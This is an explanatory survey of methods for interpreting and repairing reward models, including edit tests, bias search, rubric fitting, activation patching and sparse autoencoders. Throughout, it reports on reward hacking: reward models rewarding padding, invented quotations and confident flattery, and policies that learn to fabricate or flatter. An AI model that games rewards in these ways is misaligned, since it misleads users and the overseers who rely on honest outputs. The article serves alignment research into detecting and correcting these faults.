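Some failures may come from the edits instead of the explanations. Each test compares an edited response with the original, so it has the same problem as RATE. Suppose a behavior adds 0.5 points to the score and the editor's incidental cleanup adds 2. Removing the behavior then raises the score by 1.5, and a true explanation fails. Requiring both tests gives some protection against the opposite error, because a cleanup that makes a false explanation pass the first test will tend to make it fail the second.

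One of the paper's examples shows how an edit can change more than the mechanism being tested. The prompt was "Why can cattle fly?", and the mechanism was answering directly before giving context. The lower-scoring response was muddled and mentioned cattle having "wings or the ability to fly". Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, but this made the response more correct as well as more direct. Removing directness from the higher-scoring response was a better test because the edit kept the correct answer and moved it to the end. The score fell from 7.1 to 5.8, so directness probably mattered, though less than the first edit suggests.

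The explainer might also learn which behaviors a reward model usually likes and propose them for every pair. The researchers found almost no repetition among the three mechanisms for a given pair, but that check didn't compare mechanisms across pairs. More reassuringly, a language-model judge scored the trained explainer's mechanisms higher than GPT-4o's (1.64 versus 1.28 out of 2 on FsfairX) for describing real differences between the two responses.

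### Retraining on the shortcuts it finds

He and colleagues also used the explainer to look for shortcuts and remove them through training. They took 50 pairs for each reward model and kept only mechanisms that passed both tests and came from pairs where the model had disagreed with the human label. GPT-5.5 then filtered and grouped the remaining mechanisms. For RM-Mistral-7B, this left six shortcuts, including padding, restating the user's details, sounding more decisive, and using polished language, such as changing "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%."

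GPT-4o then wrote these shortcuts into rejected responses from ordinary preference data and left the preferred responses unchanged. After filtering, the researchers had between 528 and 811 such pairs for each reward model. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary pairs and trained the model further. Because extra training data can help regardless of its content, they also trained a control version on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary.

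| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | Control | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

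In the control, ordinary data alone produced at least 60 percent of each model's improvement on RewardHackBench. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs produced most of the improvement in FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B. The Skywork model gained about a point or less on both benchmarks, which is too small to conclude much from. Scores on JudgeBench, a general benchmark, changed by less than 2 points in either direction.

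The explanations helped improve two of the three models, even though many of them fail. That makes sense because the procedure discards explanations that fail when tested on edited responses. Nobody trained a policy against the repaired models, so it isn't known whether the policy's responses would also improve.

### Searching for biases automatically

RewardExplainer starts from differences between existing responses. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) starts the same way but then has a language model vary its guesses, which can lead to features that no existing response has. The paper defines a bias as a feature that raises the reward model's score on average but makes a response worse according to a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

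The researchers listed 20 topics, such as workplace emails and conspiracy theories, and had language models generate prompts and responses for each. Another language model read the responses and their scores and suggested features that might explain the scores. The researchers reversed the scores it read so that the responses the reward model had scored highest appeared to be the worst, which encouraged it to look for flaws in them. Over five rounds, they tested each suggested feature by rewriting responses to include it, kept the most promising features and asked for variations on them.

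The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time. The search produced 17 candidate biases across seven topics, and 10 were statistically significant on new prompts for both the reward model and the judge.

The strangest preference was for three spaces between words. A typo in one response led the language model to suggest spelling errors, which the reward model penalized. In the next round, the language model tried repeated words, which the reward model also penalized, then extra spacing, which it rewarded, and finally triple spaces. In responses to political questions, triple spacing raised the score by 1.0 to 1.3 points on average, although the judge preferred it only 2 percent of the time.

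The effect depended heavily on the topic. Triple spacing added 2.4 points to responses about conspiracy theories but subtracted 3.7 points from workplace emails. Averaging over all prompts would have hidden much of this difference, and a developer who tested only emails would have concluded that the model handles spacing sensibly.

A more worrying bias appeared when users asked about events that never happened. The reward model gave higher scores to responses with an invented quotation from a named official or organization. One rewrite added that "Continental Times editor-in-chief Jane Doe" had denied a story. The researchers then tested more broadly for a bias toward subtle false details about the made-up event. Adding such details raised the score by 2.5 points, but the judge preferred the responses containing them only 16 percent of the time. A policy trained on such scores could learn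 to make things up convincingly.

Not every bias on the list is so clearly bad. The reward model favored telling people who believed conspiracy theories to see a mental health professional if the topic was distressing them. The judge usually preferred responses without this advice, but some people might find it considerate. A bias here is a disagreement between two models, so someone still has to decide which is right. The researchers did check the list by hand and removed features that people wouldn't consider undesirable.

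Wang and colleagues compare rewrites with the original responses, without RATE's second rewrite. Because results can depend on the rewriter, they use three different language models and look for effects that appear with at least two. Using long bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos, which failed this test, raised the score by 6.4 points with one rewriter but by only 0.3 and 1.0 with the others. The effects measured with any two rewriters on the same response had a correlation of only about 0.5, so the averages are much more dependable than the result of any one edit.

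The search can also miss biases. When the researchers planted known biases in a reward model, the first round was best at finding features that appeared in some responses but not in others. It can't suggest a feature that appears in none of the responses, so the later rounds may be important. A bias in the reward model also won't necessarily reach the policy. For example, a language model almost never writes triple spaces, so training may never reinforce them even though the reward model gives them higher scores.

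### Describing the preference data

Some of what a reward model rewards comes from its training data, which researchers can study directly. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those people express in it. For example, if both responses in every pair use bullet points, the labels can't show whether people like bullet points.

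The method first converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one response's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such lists into a few recognizable parts, describes the difference using about four of 32 possible features. A language model then names each feature, such as "uses emojis", based on pairs where that feature is strong. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with length held constant.

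Predicting people's choices from the features recovered 67 percent of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing. For 60 percent of the explanations people wrote in one dataset, at least one of the pair's active features matched the explanation, compared with 33 percent for randomly chosen inactive features.

On LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the refused requests were for toxic content. A reward model trained on this data chose the safe response in only 8.9 percent of safety tests, where guessing would have scored 25 percent. The researchers used this description of the data to repair the model. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained it. Its score rose to 46.2 percent, with no measurable loss elsewhere.

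Other features are easier to misread. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasized sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The examples suggest that sustainability wasn't relevant to what users had asked. Annotators probably didn't object to sustainability itself, since most of them leaned to the center or left. But a reward model could learn to penalize the subject even when it is relevant.

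Preference data alone can't show whether a reward model has learned a particular preference. Movva and colleagues note that their features are correlated with people's choices but may not have caused them. A reward model can also exaggerate a preference in its data, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found with jargon. A developer would need to edit responses and rescore them to find out what the model rewards.

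### Writing a rubric that matches a reward model

A list of features doesn't include a rule for combining them into a verdict. *Inverse Constitutional AI* instead looks for a set of written principles that a language model can use to reproduce the annotators' choices in preference data. OpenAI applied a similar idea to reward models in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its method, Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), searches for a rubric that makes a language-model judge agree with a reward model as closely as possible.

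For each pair of responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x, the reward model's scores imply a probability that y₁ is better. The judge, reading the rubric, gives its own probability. ARGO looks for the rubric that makes this quantity smallest:

E[KL(P_RM(y₁ > y₂ | x) ‖ P_judge(y₁ > y₂ | x, rubric))]

KL measures the distance between probabilities, and is also used to keep a policy close to its starting point. Suppose the reward model gives y₁ an 80 percent chance. If the judge also gives it 80 percent, the distance is 0. At 60 percent the distance is 0.09, and at 20 percent it is 0.83. The penalty is therefore small when the judge favors the same response with the wrong degree of confidence, and large when it confidently picks the other response.

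Rubrics are text, so ARGO finds them by reinforcement learning. A language model writes several candidate rubrics, and the judge, whose weights stay fixed, applies each one to a set of response pairs. Each rubric's score measures how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's. Training makes the language model more likely to write rubrics like the high-scoring ones. ARGO also reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the language model's instructions to reflect what worked.

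### Rubrics from two groups of people

Sodhi and colleagues used ARGO on two reward models. One had learned from a general population similar to ChatGPT's users, and the other from experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies.

The rubric for the general population's model put relevance and concrete results first, describing the latter as "Highly valued even if minor inaccuracies." It also favored accepting the user's premise and using a confident, affirming tone. The experts' rubric emphasized following instructions and being accurate. It called for refusals to be under 60 words and penalized false claims of having done something, such as sending an email. OpenAI warns that training on the preferences of the general population's model could produce confident errors and flattery, like the sycophancy in an earlier version of GPT-4o.

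Sodhi and colleagues say that these rubrics reflect differences both between the two groups of people and between the prompts and responses each group saw. If the experts' prompts contained more requests that a chatbot should refuse, for example, refusals would matter more in their rubric even if the two groups felt the same way about them.

A third reward model was trained on people's judgments of how web pages looked. Its rubric gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one comparison, the model gave the higher score to a better-looking page with broken buttons. That is reasonable for a model trained on appearance, but a policy trained only on its scores would have little incentive to make the buttons work. OpenAI suggests adding a separate reward for functionality.

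### What a matching rubric leaves unexplained

For the general population, rubrics trained to match the reward model reached about 76 percent accuracy on new pairs, compared with about 64 percent for rubrics trained on people's original choices. Sodhi and colleagues think this is because a reward model smooths out noise in people's choices, giving the search a cleaner target.

This is plausible, but it doesn't mean that the first set of rubrics describes people better. Elsewhere the post defines accuracy as agreement with the reward model. If both figures were calculated that way, the rubrics trained to match the reward model had an advantage. If each set was compared with its own kind of label, the second set had labels that were harder to predict, because people's choices are less consistent.

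In either case, the judge and the reward model still disagree on about a quarter of pairs. Some of these may be close calls, where the reward model gives both responses nearly the same score. Others may involve a preference that the rubric leaves out. The overall accuracy doesn't show how many disagreements are of each kind, but a developer could start by checking those where the reward model's two scores are far apart.

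A rubric can match a reward model's choices without describing what the model rewards. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, the length model and the correctness model picked the same response 80 times. A rubric of "prefer the correct answer" would therefore match the length model 80 percent of the time, better than ARGO's 76 percent, but would be entirely wrong as an explanation because that model rewards length. He and colleagues found the same gap in practice, where GPT-4o's descriptions often predicted which response scored higher but failed the editing tests.

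Researchers can address this by combining the two approaches. If a rubric lists a confident tone as something a reward model favors, they can make responses more confident, change nothing else and see whether the scores rise. OpenAI's post doesn't report such a test. Its findings about flattery and confident tone are believable because other researchers have found similar preferences with other methods, but the rubrics alone are better treated as hypotheses.

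The judge also has to interpret the rubric. In the experts' case, early rubrics had elaborate rules, such as capping the overall score if a response invented a citation. Later rubrics dropped most of these rules and left the judge to combine the criteria, and accuracy improved. As a result, the more accurate rubrics give less information about how the reward model trades off the criteria. Two developers could read the same rubric and disagree about whether "be accurate" or "be natural" takes priority when they conflict.

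A rubric can also match the reward model well on ordinary responses but miss preferences that only appear on unusual ones. If none of the pairs contains triple spaces, a rubric can leave out the reward model's preference about spacing without losing accuracy. Reinforcement learning can move a policy away from ordinary responses, so these gaps may matter more during training than one would expect from the rubric's accuracy.

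Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that ARGO writes one rubric for a whole domain, which may be too coarse when the domain includes both sales reports and legal documents. They suggest adding criteria that depend on the prompt. They also don't know whether editing a rubric would fix the behavior it describes. As future work, they propose deleting the line that favors accepting the user's premise and training a policy with a judge that follows the edited rubric. The policy might stay just as agreeable or develop a new fault.

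## Explaining scores from a reward model's internal activations

Editing a response can show that a change affects its score, but not how the network computed the new score. Researchers with access to a reward model's weights can also record its activations, the numbers it computes between the text and the score, and alter them to see how the score changes. But activations have no labels, so a researcher might find that one of them raised the score by 2 points without knowing whether it represents accuracy, length or something that has no name.

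### Splitting a score into parts

The reward head computes the score as r = w · h + b, where h is the last token's hidden state, w is the list of learned weights, and b is a constant that some models add. The hidden state is a running total. It starts as a list of numbers that represents the token, and each component of the network adds another list to it. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then processes each token separately. A model with 32 layers has 64 of these components.

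Because h is a sum, the score splits exactly into one term per component:

r = w · h₀ + w · c₁ + w · c₂ + … + w · c₆₄ + b

h₀ is the starting list, and c₁ to c₆₄ are the lists that the components add.

Suppose a network has three components and a hidden state with two entries, where h₀ and b are zero and w is (1, −2). For the tax answer that scored 2.3, the early component adds (0.3, 0.1), the middle one adds (0.4, −0.5) and the late one adds (0.2, −0.3). These sum to (0.9, −0.7), so the score is 0.9 + 1.4 = 2.3. The early component contributes 0.1 points, the middle one 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 and the late one 0.8. If the early component contributes 0.0 points to the answer that scored 0.8, the middle one 0.2 and the late one 0.6, then the middle component accounts for 1.2 points of the 1.5-point gap.

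Real models usually rescale the hidden state just before the reward head. For any one response, this multiplies every component's list of numbers by the same factors, so the components' contributions still add up to the score. But changing one component changes the rescaling, which changes every other component's contribution.

### Why an exact sum can mislead

Each component takes the running total as its input, so its output also affects what later components add. The split counts only a component's direct contribution. To measure its full effect, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on both responses, then rerun it on the preferred response with one component's output replaced by its output for the other response. Later components recompute from the changed total, and researchers measure how much the score changes.

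In the example with three components, patching could give these results:

| Component | Contribution to first answer | Contribution to second answer | Share of the gap | Fall in first answer's score when patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Middle | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Late | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The early component, which may detect whether the answer gives a filing deadline, adds little to the score directly, but the other two depend on it. Patching it makes them respond as they would to the second answer, and the whole gap disappears. The middle component has the largest share of the gap, but patching it has the smallest effect. The patch removes 1.2 points, but the late component then adds 1.9 instead of 0.8, so the score falls by only 0.1.

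In *reward-lens*, an open-source library for this kind of analysis, Nadaf (2026) compared the two measures on the open reward models Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM. The split put the last MLP among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 preference pairs for every model and category he reports.

Patching gave different results. In one Skywork pair about helpfulness, the last three MLPs contributed 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points, but patching the late MLPs had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.3 points, and patching the second changed it by 11.5. In a pair about correctness, patching attention components in the middle of the network had the largest effects.

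Nadaf ranked all 64 components by each measure and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one reverses the other (as in the table above) and 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged −0.26 on Skywork and −0.03 on ArmoRM, so components with larger contributions did not tend to have larger effects.

Each of these averages covers only three preference pairs, because Nadaf used one pair for each of three categories. The six correlations ranged from −0.45 to +0.13. Speed is one obstacle to a larger test, since splitting the scores for a pair took about 10 seconds but patching all 64 components took about 30 minutes.

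Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, arguing that other parts of the network can make up for a late component but not for an early one. This can't be the full explanation for the last MLP, because only the rescaling and the reward head come after it. Patching it should change the score by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two responses' scores. An effect near zero suggests that it contributed about the same to both, or that the patch didn't line up the last tokens of two texts of different lengths.

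The large effects of early components also need careful interpretation. Patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.3 points, almost five times the average gap of 6.4 points between Skywork's scores for the two responses in a helpfulness pair. The patch must therefore have done more than turn a good response into a worse one. It combined the words of one response with the early processing of another, a mixture that no real text would produce. The result shows that the model can't work without its first layer, which would be true whatever it rewarded. The library has a check for patched activations that look unlike normal ones, but Nadaf calls it only a partial fix.

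The library's built-in tests for biases are smaller still, with one to three pairs per bias. They suggest that Skywork penalizes confident wording and ArmoRM rewards it, but that contrast is based on two pairs. Nadaf describes the built-in pairs as diagnostic and recommends that users supply their own.

He also looked for directions in the hidden state that correspond to concepts such as agreement or verbosity, using the difference in activations between responses with and without the property. Adding the agreement direction to Skywork's hidden state raised the score almost linearly, by about 1 point per unit. But for all six concepts, the slope was 2.8 to 2.9 times the measure of how closely the concept's direction lined up with w. The reward head alone would produce that pattern if it were the only step after the change, so the test probably adds little to the comparison with w.

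Measuring how much each component affects a score doesn't show what the component responds to, even if the measurement is reliable. The ten components that contributed most to Skywork's scores were nearly the same for helpfulness, safety and correctness, so listing them wouldn't show which quality had raised a score. An explanation needs to use parts of the model that respond to something people can name.

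### Breaking a hidden state into features

Single entries of a hidden state rarely correspond to a single idea. Networks represent far more properties than they have entries, so each property is spread over many entries and each entry plays a part in many properties. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used to describe preference data, tries to undo this mixing. It has two halves. The encoder turns the hidden state into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

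z = TopK(W_enc(h − b_pre))

ĥ = W_dec z + b_pre

W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, b_pre is a learned list of constants, and TopK keeps the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and ĥ adds up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its strength. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt hidden state.

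The limit on active features forces the autoencoder to describe hidden states with few features. Suppose many responses have hidden states near (1.4, 1.4). An autoencoder with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) would need both, each at a strength of 1.4. One that had learned the direction (0.7, 0.7) would need only that direction, at a strength of 2. If something in the text, such as a refusal, regularly produces this pattern, the new direction gives it its own feature.

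Nobody tells the autoencoder what to look for, so its features arrive without names, and researchers again use a language model to name them.

### Computing the score from features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model, SARM, whose score is a weighted sum of such features. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on hidden states from halfway through a Llama model, using the last token of each sentence in a large collection of web text. They then discarded the upper half of the Llama model, fixed the encoder's weights, and put a reward head on the feature strengths:

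r = Σ zᵢ · wᵢ

zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. The team trained the reward head and the remaining Llama layers on Skywork's preference pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. With Llama 8B, these settings give 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response.

This sum is the final step, so a feature's contribution to it is also its effect on the score. A feature with a strength of 100 and a weight of 0.0008 adds 0.08 points, and setting its strength to zero removes exactly 0.08 points. Such a match isn't guaranteed for the components of an ordinary network. SARM doesn't explain why a feature was active, because that is determined in the layers below.

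The explanation is also only as accurate as the features' names. Zhang and colleagues ran SARM on a separate preference dataset and had GPT-4o describe the passages that activated each feature. Features for ethical considerations and for calculations and programming had positive weights, while features for offensive language and harmful advice had negative ones. That is encouraging, because the signs were learned from preferences, not chosen by hand.

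Some of the published examples fit their feature names poorly. The passages for "ethical considerations" include a stock closing line that invites further questions. If the feature partly represents polite endings, SARM may be rewarding a habit of phrasing that is labeled as ethics. The "offensive" feature was active on a mild joke about nationalities in a bar. One sentence about reusable code appears under both "calculations and programming" and "general advice".

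GPT-4o also rated how consistently a feature's passages followed one pattern, from 1 (no pattern) to 5 (no exceptions). This rating measures whether the passages share a pattern, not whether another description would fit them better. In an extended version, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), the team acknowledges that features are not guaranteed to match human concepts.

Zhang and colleagues also took the feature most associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for other responses. Changing a weight can affect only the responses where its feature is active, so this result shows that the feature was active mainly where it should be. Developers might use such a feature to adjust a reward model without retraining it, and *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses formatting features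 in existing reward models to correct biases.

The design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. The table shows results on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark described earlier.

| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SARM, lower half of Llama 8B | 4.3 billion | 73.6 |
| The same, autoencoder trained on every token | 4.3 billion | 71.5 |
| The same, encoder replaced by a random layer | 4.3 billion | 68.4 |
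| Skywork reward model, all of Llama 8B | 7.5 billion | 71.8 |
| SARM, lower half of Llama 3B | 2.0 billion | 62.5 |
| SARM, lower three-quarters of Llama 3B | 2.7 billion | 64.2 |

The largest SARM did better than the Skywork model overall but slightly worse on factuality and safety. The drop to 68.4 with a random layer shows that the autoencoder's features were useful. It doesn't show how much interpretability reduces performance, which would require a comparison with an ordinary reward head trained on the same half of the same network. The comparison also includes no ordinary model similar in size to the smaller SARMs.

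With the 3-billion-parameter Llama, cutting the number of active features from 144 to 48 lowered the score only from 62.5 to 62.0. Having fewer contributions to read makes the explanations easier to check. *SparseRM* (2025) similarly trains a small reward head on selected features, and it reports accuracy that matches or exceeds that of mainstream reward models with less than 1 percent of the trainable parameters.

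### Finding features in an existing reward model

SARM requires building a new reward model, whereas *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to ordinary scalar reward models. The researchers trained two such reward models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 preference pairs about safety. They then used an autoencoder to break down hidden states from three-quarters of the way through each network into 16,384 features.

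To find the features related to safety, the researchers compared how active each one was in preferred and rejected responses:

s = (a_chosen − a_rejected) / (a_chosen + a_rejected + C)

The two *a* terms are the feature's total strength over all preferred responses and its total strength over all rejected responses. C is the average total across features, and it keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. If a feature's totals are 90 and 30 and C is 40, s is 60/160, or about 0.38. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest differences for relevance to safety, and the team kept 32 that received the top rating of 5.

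Shi and colleagues compared these ratings with human ratings of 500 randomly chosen features. GPT-4o and the human annotators gave the same rating more than 80 percent of the time and never differed by more than 2 points. This agreement is better evidence that a feature relates to safety than a language model's ratings alone, but it doesn't show whether the feature's description is right.

The top-ranked feature shows why that distinction matters. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, and rated its relevance at 5. But its s was +0.59, so it was much more active in the preferred, safer responses. The feature probably responds to text that mentions harmful material in order to refuse or criticize it. If so, the relevance rating is correct even though the description is close to the opposite of the truth.

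The features did prove useful for selecting training data. Shi and colleagues scored each preference pair higher the more its preferred response activated the safe features, and the less it activated the unsafe ones, compared with the rejected response. They flipped the labels of the 5 percent of pairs with the highest scores and trained a new reward model. The table gives the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on two parts of RewardBench.

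| Pairs with flipped labels | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Random 5 percent | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| 5 percent chosen by score gap | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| 5 percent chosen by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Flipping the pairs that the features picked out lowered the new model's accuracy on safety but not on ordinary chat, so the features had correctly identified the pairs that teach safety. Using the same scores to remove the lowest-scoring 4 percent of pairs raised safety accuracy from 92.3 to 94.2 percent in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 percent in the larger one, while removing random pairs changed it by less than one percentage point.

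These experiments changed the training data, not the features. They show that the reward model's hidden states contain information about safety, but not that its scores depend on these 32 features. To test whether they do, researchers would have to suppress the features in the original reward model and rescore the responses.

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a forum post, describes a search for the features that most raise or lower the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model. One commenter found the features superficial because one of them penalized web addresses, which are often useful. The features may seem superficial because the method is limited or because the reward model itself is superficial.

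The same discussion suggests using a sparse autoencoder in editing experiments like those described earlier, to check whether an edit changed other features that affect the score. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses autoencoders for a related problem, where a paraphrase reverses a model's preference. The paper traces this to features that predict preferences well but change easily with the wording.

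### What the hidden state contains and the score leaves out

Researchers can also test whether the hidden state contains particular information. They keep the reward model fixed and train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label such as "harmful" from the hidden state. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) does this for harmlessness and the five HelpSteer attributes. Its benchmark, MRMBench, has an easy version with two labels per attribute and a hard version with three.

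On the easy version, probes on one of the best reward models, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, averaged 79.6 percent, compared with 75.2 percent for a baseline built on the same Llama model. The difference was largest for harmlessness, where the probes scored 90.9 percent and the baseline 80.4 percent. No reward model ranked near the top on all six attributes.

Some of these figures are probably weak evidence about the hidden states. Probes on five reward models from several model families all reached exactly 90.9 percent accuracy on complexity, most likely because they predicted the most common label for nearly every response. The harmlessness results are more informative because accuracy ranged from 54.5 to 90.9 percent.

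When the probes work, a developer can recover separate judgments, such as safety and helpfulness, that the score combines. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) builds on this idea by computing five rubric scores from a single hidden state in one pass through the network.

A successful probe doesn't show that the reward model used the information the probe found. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes this point about neural networks in general, citing work in which networks encoded properties that their original task didn't require. Some differences in a reward model's hidden state leave the score unchanged, as shown earlier, and a probe can pick those up too.

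This is a problem for Wang and colleagues' method for explaining single scores. They group hidden states into clusters for each attribute and measure how far a new response is from each cluster's center. They take a short distance to mean that the score relies on that attribute. For example, a refusal to explain how to make a pipe bomb was close to the harmlessness centers. But the distance mostly shows which responses the new one resembles, and much of it could lie in directions that the reward head ignores.

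Distance was more useful for identifying responses that the reward model might score unreliably. The researchers trained a policy but skipped any response that was far from every center. With GPT-4 as the judge, this policy won 62.5 percent of comparisons with the starting model. A policy trained without skipping responses won about 57 percent, and one trained with the same number skipped at random won 54.3 percent. Each figure comes from a single training run.

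Wang and colleagues also trained ten reward models and used each to train a policy. Reward models with more accurate probes produced better policies, with correlations above 0.8 for every attribute. However, the reward models differed mainly in size and amount of preference data, and increasing either could improve both the probes and the policies. The correlations therefore don't show that what the probes measure made the policies better.

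Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, tested more directly whether the score discards something useful. They used training methods in which the policy writes several responses to a prompt and learns from how each one's score compares with the group's average. Their method, GraphAE, first adjusts the scores so that responses with similar hidden states in the reward model get similar scores. It finds the adjusted scores x that minimize:

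Σᵢ (xᵢ − rᵢ)² + λ Σ Kᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

The second sum runs over pairs of responses. Here, rᵢ is a response's original score, Kᵢⱼ is close to 1 when two hidden states are close together and close to 0 when they are far apart, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. If two responses score 3 and 1 and λ is 1, the adjusted scores are 2.33 and 1.67 when K is 1, and 2.83 and 1.17 when K is 0.1. The method therefore leaves most of the gap between the scores in place when the hidden states differ.

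With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, this raised the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 51.5 to 57.8 percent and on AlpacaEval from 35.9 to 44.2 percent. The gains were usually smaller with a Llama policy, and one on AlpacaEval was only half a percentage point.

The control experiments are the strongest part of this work. Pulling all scores toward the group's average or measuring similarity by the scores themselves helped little. Assigning the hidden states to the wrong responses made the policy worse than ordinary training. Using the policy's own hidden states instead of the reward model's gave part of the improvement, so some of the benefit comes from knowing which responses are generally alike. The rest seems to come from information in the reward model's hidden states that its scores don't capture. Li and colleagues use this information without identifying it, so their method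 improves training but doesn't explain the scores.

### Are reward models easier to interpret than text generators?

Nadaf argues that reward models are in several respects easier to interpret than generative language models. A researcher has to explain one number instead of the probabilities of some 50,000 possible next tokens. The weights w provide a fixed direction against which to measure activations, and preference pairs can serve as the contrasting inputs for patching.

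In 2020, Michaud and colleagues published what they believed was the first work to apply neural-network interpretability methods to rewards. They gave a different argument, that goals may be simpler than the means of achieving them. They borrowed the example of a passenger who can't predict a driver's turns in an unfamiliar city but knows that the car will end up at the airport. They expected the difference in complexity to grow, because agents would become more capable while human goals stayed about as complex.

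Michaud and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward in Atari games, then blurred parts of the screen to see which parts affected the prediction. In the game Seaquest, the network relied on the score display, so it could predict a point without understanding the game. Removing the display made its predictions much noisier, but a policy trained on them still earned 540 points, compared with 712 when the display was visible. Blurring the screen had shown what the network relied on, but not how much a policy would suffer without it. Michaud and colleagues warn that such tools can give a false sense of security because they may miss problems.

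One reason for the mismatch is that different rewards can encourage the same behavior. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, tried to make use of this by finding the simplest equivalent of a reward before looking at it. They used a known rule for changing a reward without changing the best policy:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent in situation s takes action a and arrives in situation s′. Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each situation, and γ, slightly less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. If Φ measures closeness to a goal, for example, the agent gains reward for steps toward the goal and loses reward for steps away. Over a whole route, these changes add up to an amount that depends only on where the agent started. Jenner and Gleave searched for the Φ that made a reward as sparse or as smooth as possible.

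In a small grid world, this method turned confusing rewards back into something close to a single reward for reaching the goal. It worked less well on rewards that a network had learned from preferences, which still looked noisy afterwards. The researchers think the remaining noise reflects real errors in what the network learned. If so, no equivalent reward would look simple.

The technique helps little with a reward model that scores a whole response at once. The corresponding freedom there is to add a constant to every score for a prompt, and comparing responses to the same prompt already removes that constant. The reasons one response scores higher than another may still be complicated. For example, a reward model that can tell a correct tax answer from a wrong one needs some of the knowledge required to write the correct one.

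Nadaf's own results also weaken his suggestion that a single output leaves more room for one part of the network to make up for another, which would make causes harder to find. Text generators have a similar problem. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026), the outputs of some attention heads, the units within an attention component, predicted a model's leaning between possible answers with correlations of up to 0.97, but changing those heads didn't consistently affect the answer more than changing randomly chosen ones.

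A single score and a fixed w make experiments on reward models easier to set up and measure. They may not make the results easier to understand, because the network below the reward head is an ordinary language model. A fair test would apply the same methods to a reward model and the language model it came from, and compare how many explanations patching confirms for each.

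## Tracing and repairing a faulty reward

Suppose a chatbot starts flattering its users after an update. Its developers can look up the scores its responses received in training and confirm that the flattering ones did well. But they can't tell from the scores whether the reward model was rewarding the flattery or something that came with it, such as a clear opening line. The scores also don't show that the reward model was at fault, because other parts of training could have caused the flattery.

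### Where a fault can come from

A policy can pick up a bad behavior from the labels, the reward model, the way developers combine several rewards, the reinforcement learning algorithm (the optimizer), or the language model that training started from.

| Possible source | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Labels | When two responses differ only in the behavior, labelers prefer the one that has it |
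| Reward model | The reward model prefers the behavior in such pairs, but labelers don't |
| Mix of rewards | The behavior pays only under the new weights, and restoring the old weights removes it |
| Optimizer | The policy learns the behavior although the total reward doesn't favor it, or stops when only the algorithm changes |
| Starting model | The behavior is already common before reinforcement learning begins |

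Bharadwaj and colleagues found examples of the first two. The reward models favored lists about as much as people did, but favored jargon far more. Researchers can use tools such as ARGO and RewardExplainer to find candidate behaviors to test this way.

An optimizer can encourage behavior that the reward model doesn't favor. Some algorithms spread the penalty for a bad response evenly over its tokens, so a penalty of 1 is 0.01 per token for a 100-token answer but only 0.001 for a 1,000-token answer. Training then discourages each token of a long wrong answer less, and the policy's wrong answers may get longer. A developer wouldn't find this length bias in the reward model because it comes from the optimizer.

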